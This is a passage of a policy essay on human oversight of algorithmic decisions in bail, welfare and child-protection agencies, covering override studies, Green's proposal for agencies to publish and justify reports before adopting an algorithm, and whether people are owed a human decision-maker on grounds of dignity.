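In laboratory research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others. Elections did not have the same benefit for the bail judges studied in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024). Just before competitive partisan elections, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

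Some agencies require a written reason or a supervisor's approval for each override. Green thinks researchers should test such requirements. They help most if they deter bad overrides more than good ones. If a requirement halved both kinds in the opening example, caseworkers would fix 100 errors and create about 143. The agency would have 543 errors instead of 585, but it would have even fewer with no overrides.

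Requiring more overrides can also introduce errors. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose an agency responds by telling its caseworkers to override 10 per cent of the system's decisions when only 5 per cent are wrong. Even if they correct all 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, their other 500 overrides will replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

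The bail study suggests giving more discretion to people who use it well. Angelova and colleagues propose learning from the most skilled judges and, where that fails, constraining the least skilled. They had about 610 cases per judge on average, and an agency would need similarly long records to distinguish skill from luck. Their results do not show that a judge who learned to consider a defendant's finances would outperform the algorithm.

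An agency can also choose a system that needs less checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both 76 per cent reliable, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

### Putting the burden on the agency

Green thinks better design could improve human oversight, but not enough for it to serve as the main safeguard. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. He would instead require an agency to publish a report before it uses an algorithm in serious decisions. The report would have to justify the algorithm and include experimental evidence that people can oversee it. The experiments would start with lay volunteers and continue with the officials who would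 oversee the algorithm in practice. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition. For the rest, he proposes that the algorithm's role depend on how far it can be trusted and how much discretion the decision requires.

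| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research demonstrates a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited supervision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research demonstrates a benefit |

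In the benefit case, a well-tested program could compare the woman's declared income with her recorded income, but a person would have to decide whether she had cheated. For routine decisions, Green's position is close to Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

His proposal would also make it harder for managers to blame their staff. In Detroit, for example, police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

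Requiring proof in advance also has a drawback. The best evidence that hotline staff could catch errors came from an accident after the county had started using the tool. Researchers could not ethically have arranged it beforehand, because they would have had to show staff false scores in real cases of suspected abuse. A laboratory test might have missed the staff's skill, or found a skill that would disappear under a heavy workload. Green would therefore require agencies to keep monitoring oversight once the algorithm is in use. An independent reviewer would still have to check the agencies' reports, because an agency that wants to buy a system has a motive to design a test the system will pass.

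### Dignity and the error count

Evidence about accuracy can refute the claim that people should have the last word because they reliably catch mistakes. It can also show how much harm results from relying on human judgement. If the bail judges' overrides add 2.4 percentage points to misconduct, about 24 more people in every 1,000 released miss court or are rearrested. Anyone who thinks defendants are owed a human judge has to justify that harm, including to the victims of the additional crimes.

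These figures do not show whether defendants are owed a human decision-maker. A defendant may want someone who recognises him or answers to him for the result, and none of these studies measured that. Tasioulas can accept every number in the bail study and still think that a long prison sentence should be decided by a human, even if the results are worse.

Research on overrides is relevant to dignity when it shows how people reach their decisions. If job-centre staff confirm a profile because they are short of time, the unemployed person gets neither a correction nor real consideration. A judge who gives more weight to race than to a defendant's circumstances also fails to treat him as an individual, so her involvement may harm the dignity it is meant to protect.

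*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on oversight focuses on the decision-maker when it should focus on the person affected. Even if a judge or caseworker uses an algorithm well, that person may have no chance to understand, question or change the decision. The bail judges usually decided before they saw the defendant, and the hotline staff worked from calls and records about a family, so neither study tests what happens when a reviewer has to hear from the person whose liberty or income is at stake.

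An agency could test whether calling claimants reduces mistakes by randomly assigning disputed cases to reviewers who see only the file or to reviewers who must also phone the claimant. If the calls led to fewer mistakes, accuracy alone would justify a hearing. If they made no difference, the argument for a hearing would rest on the claimant's right to one.
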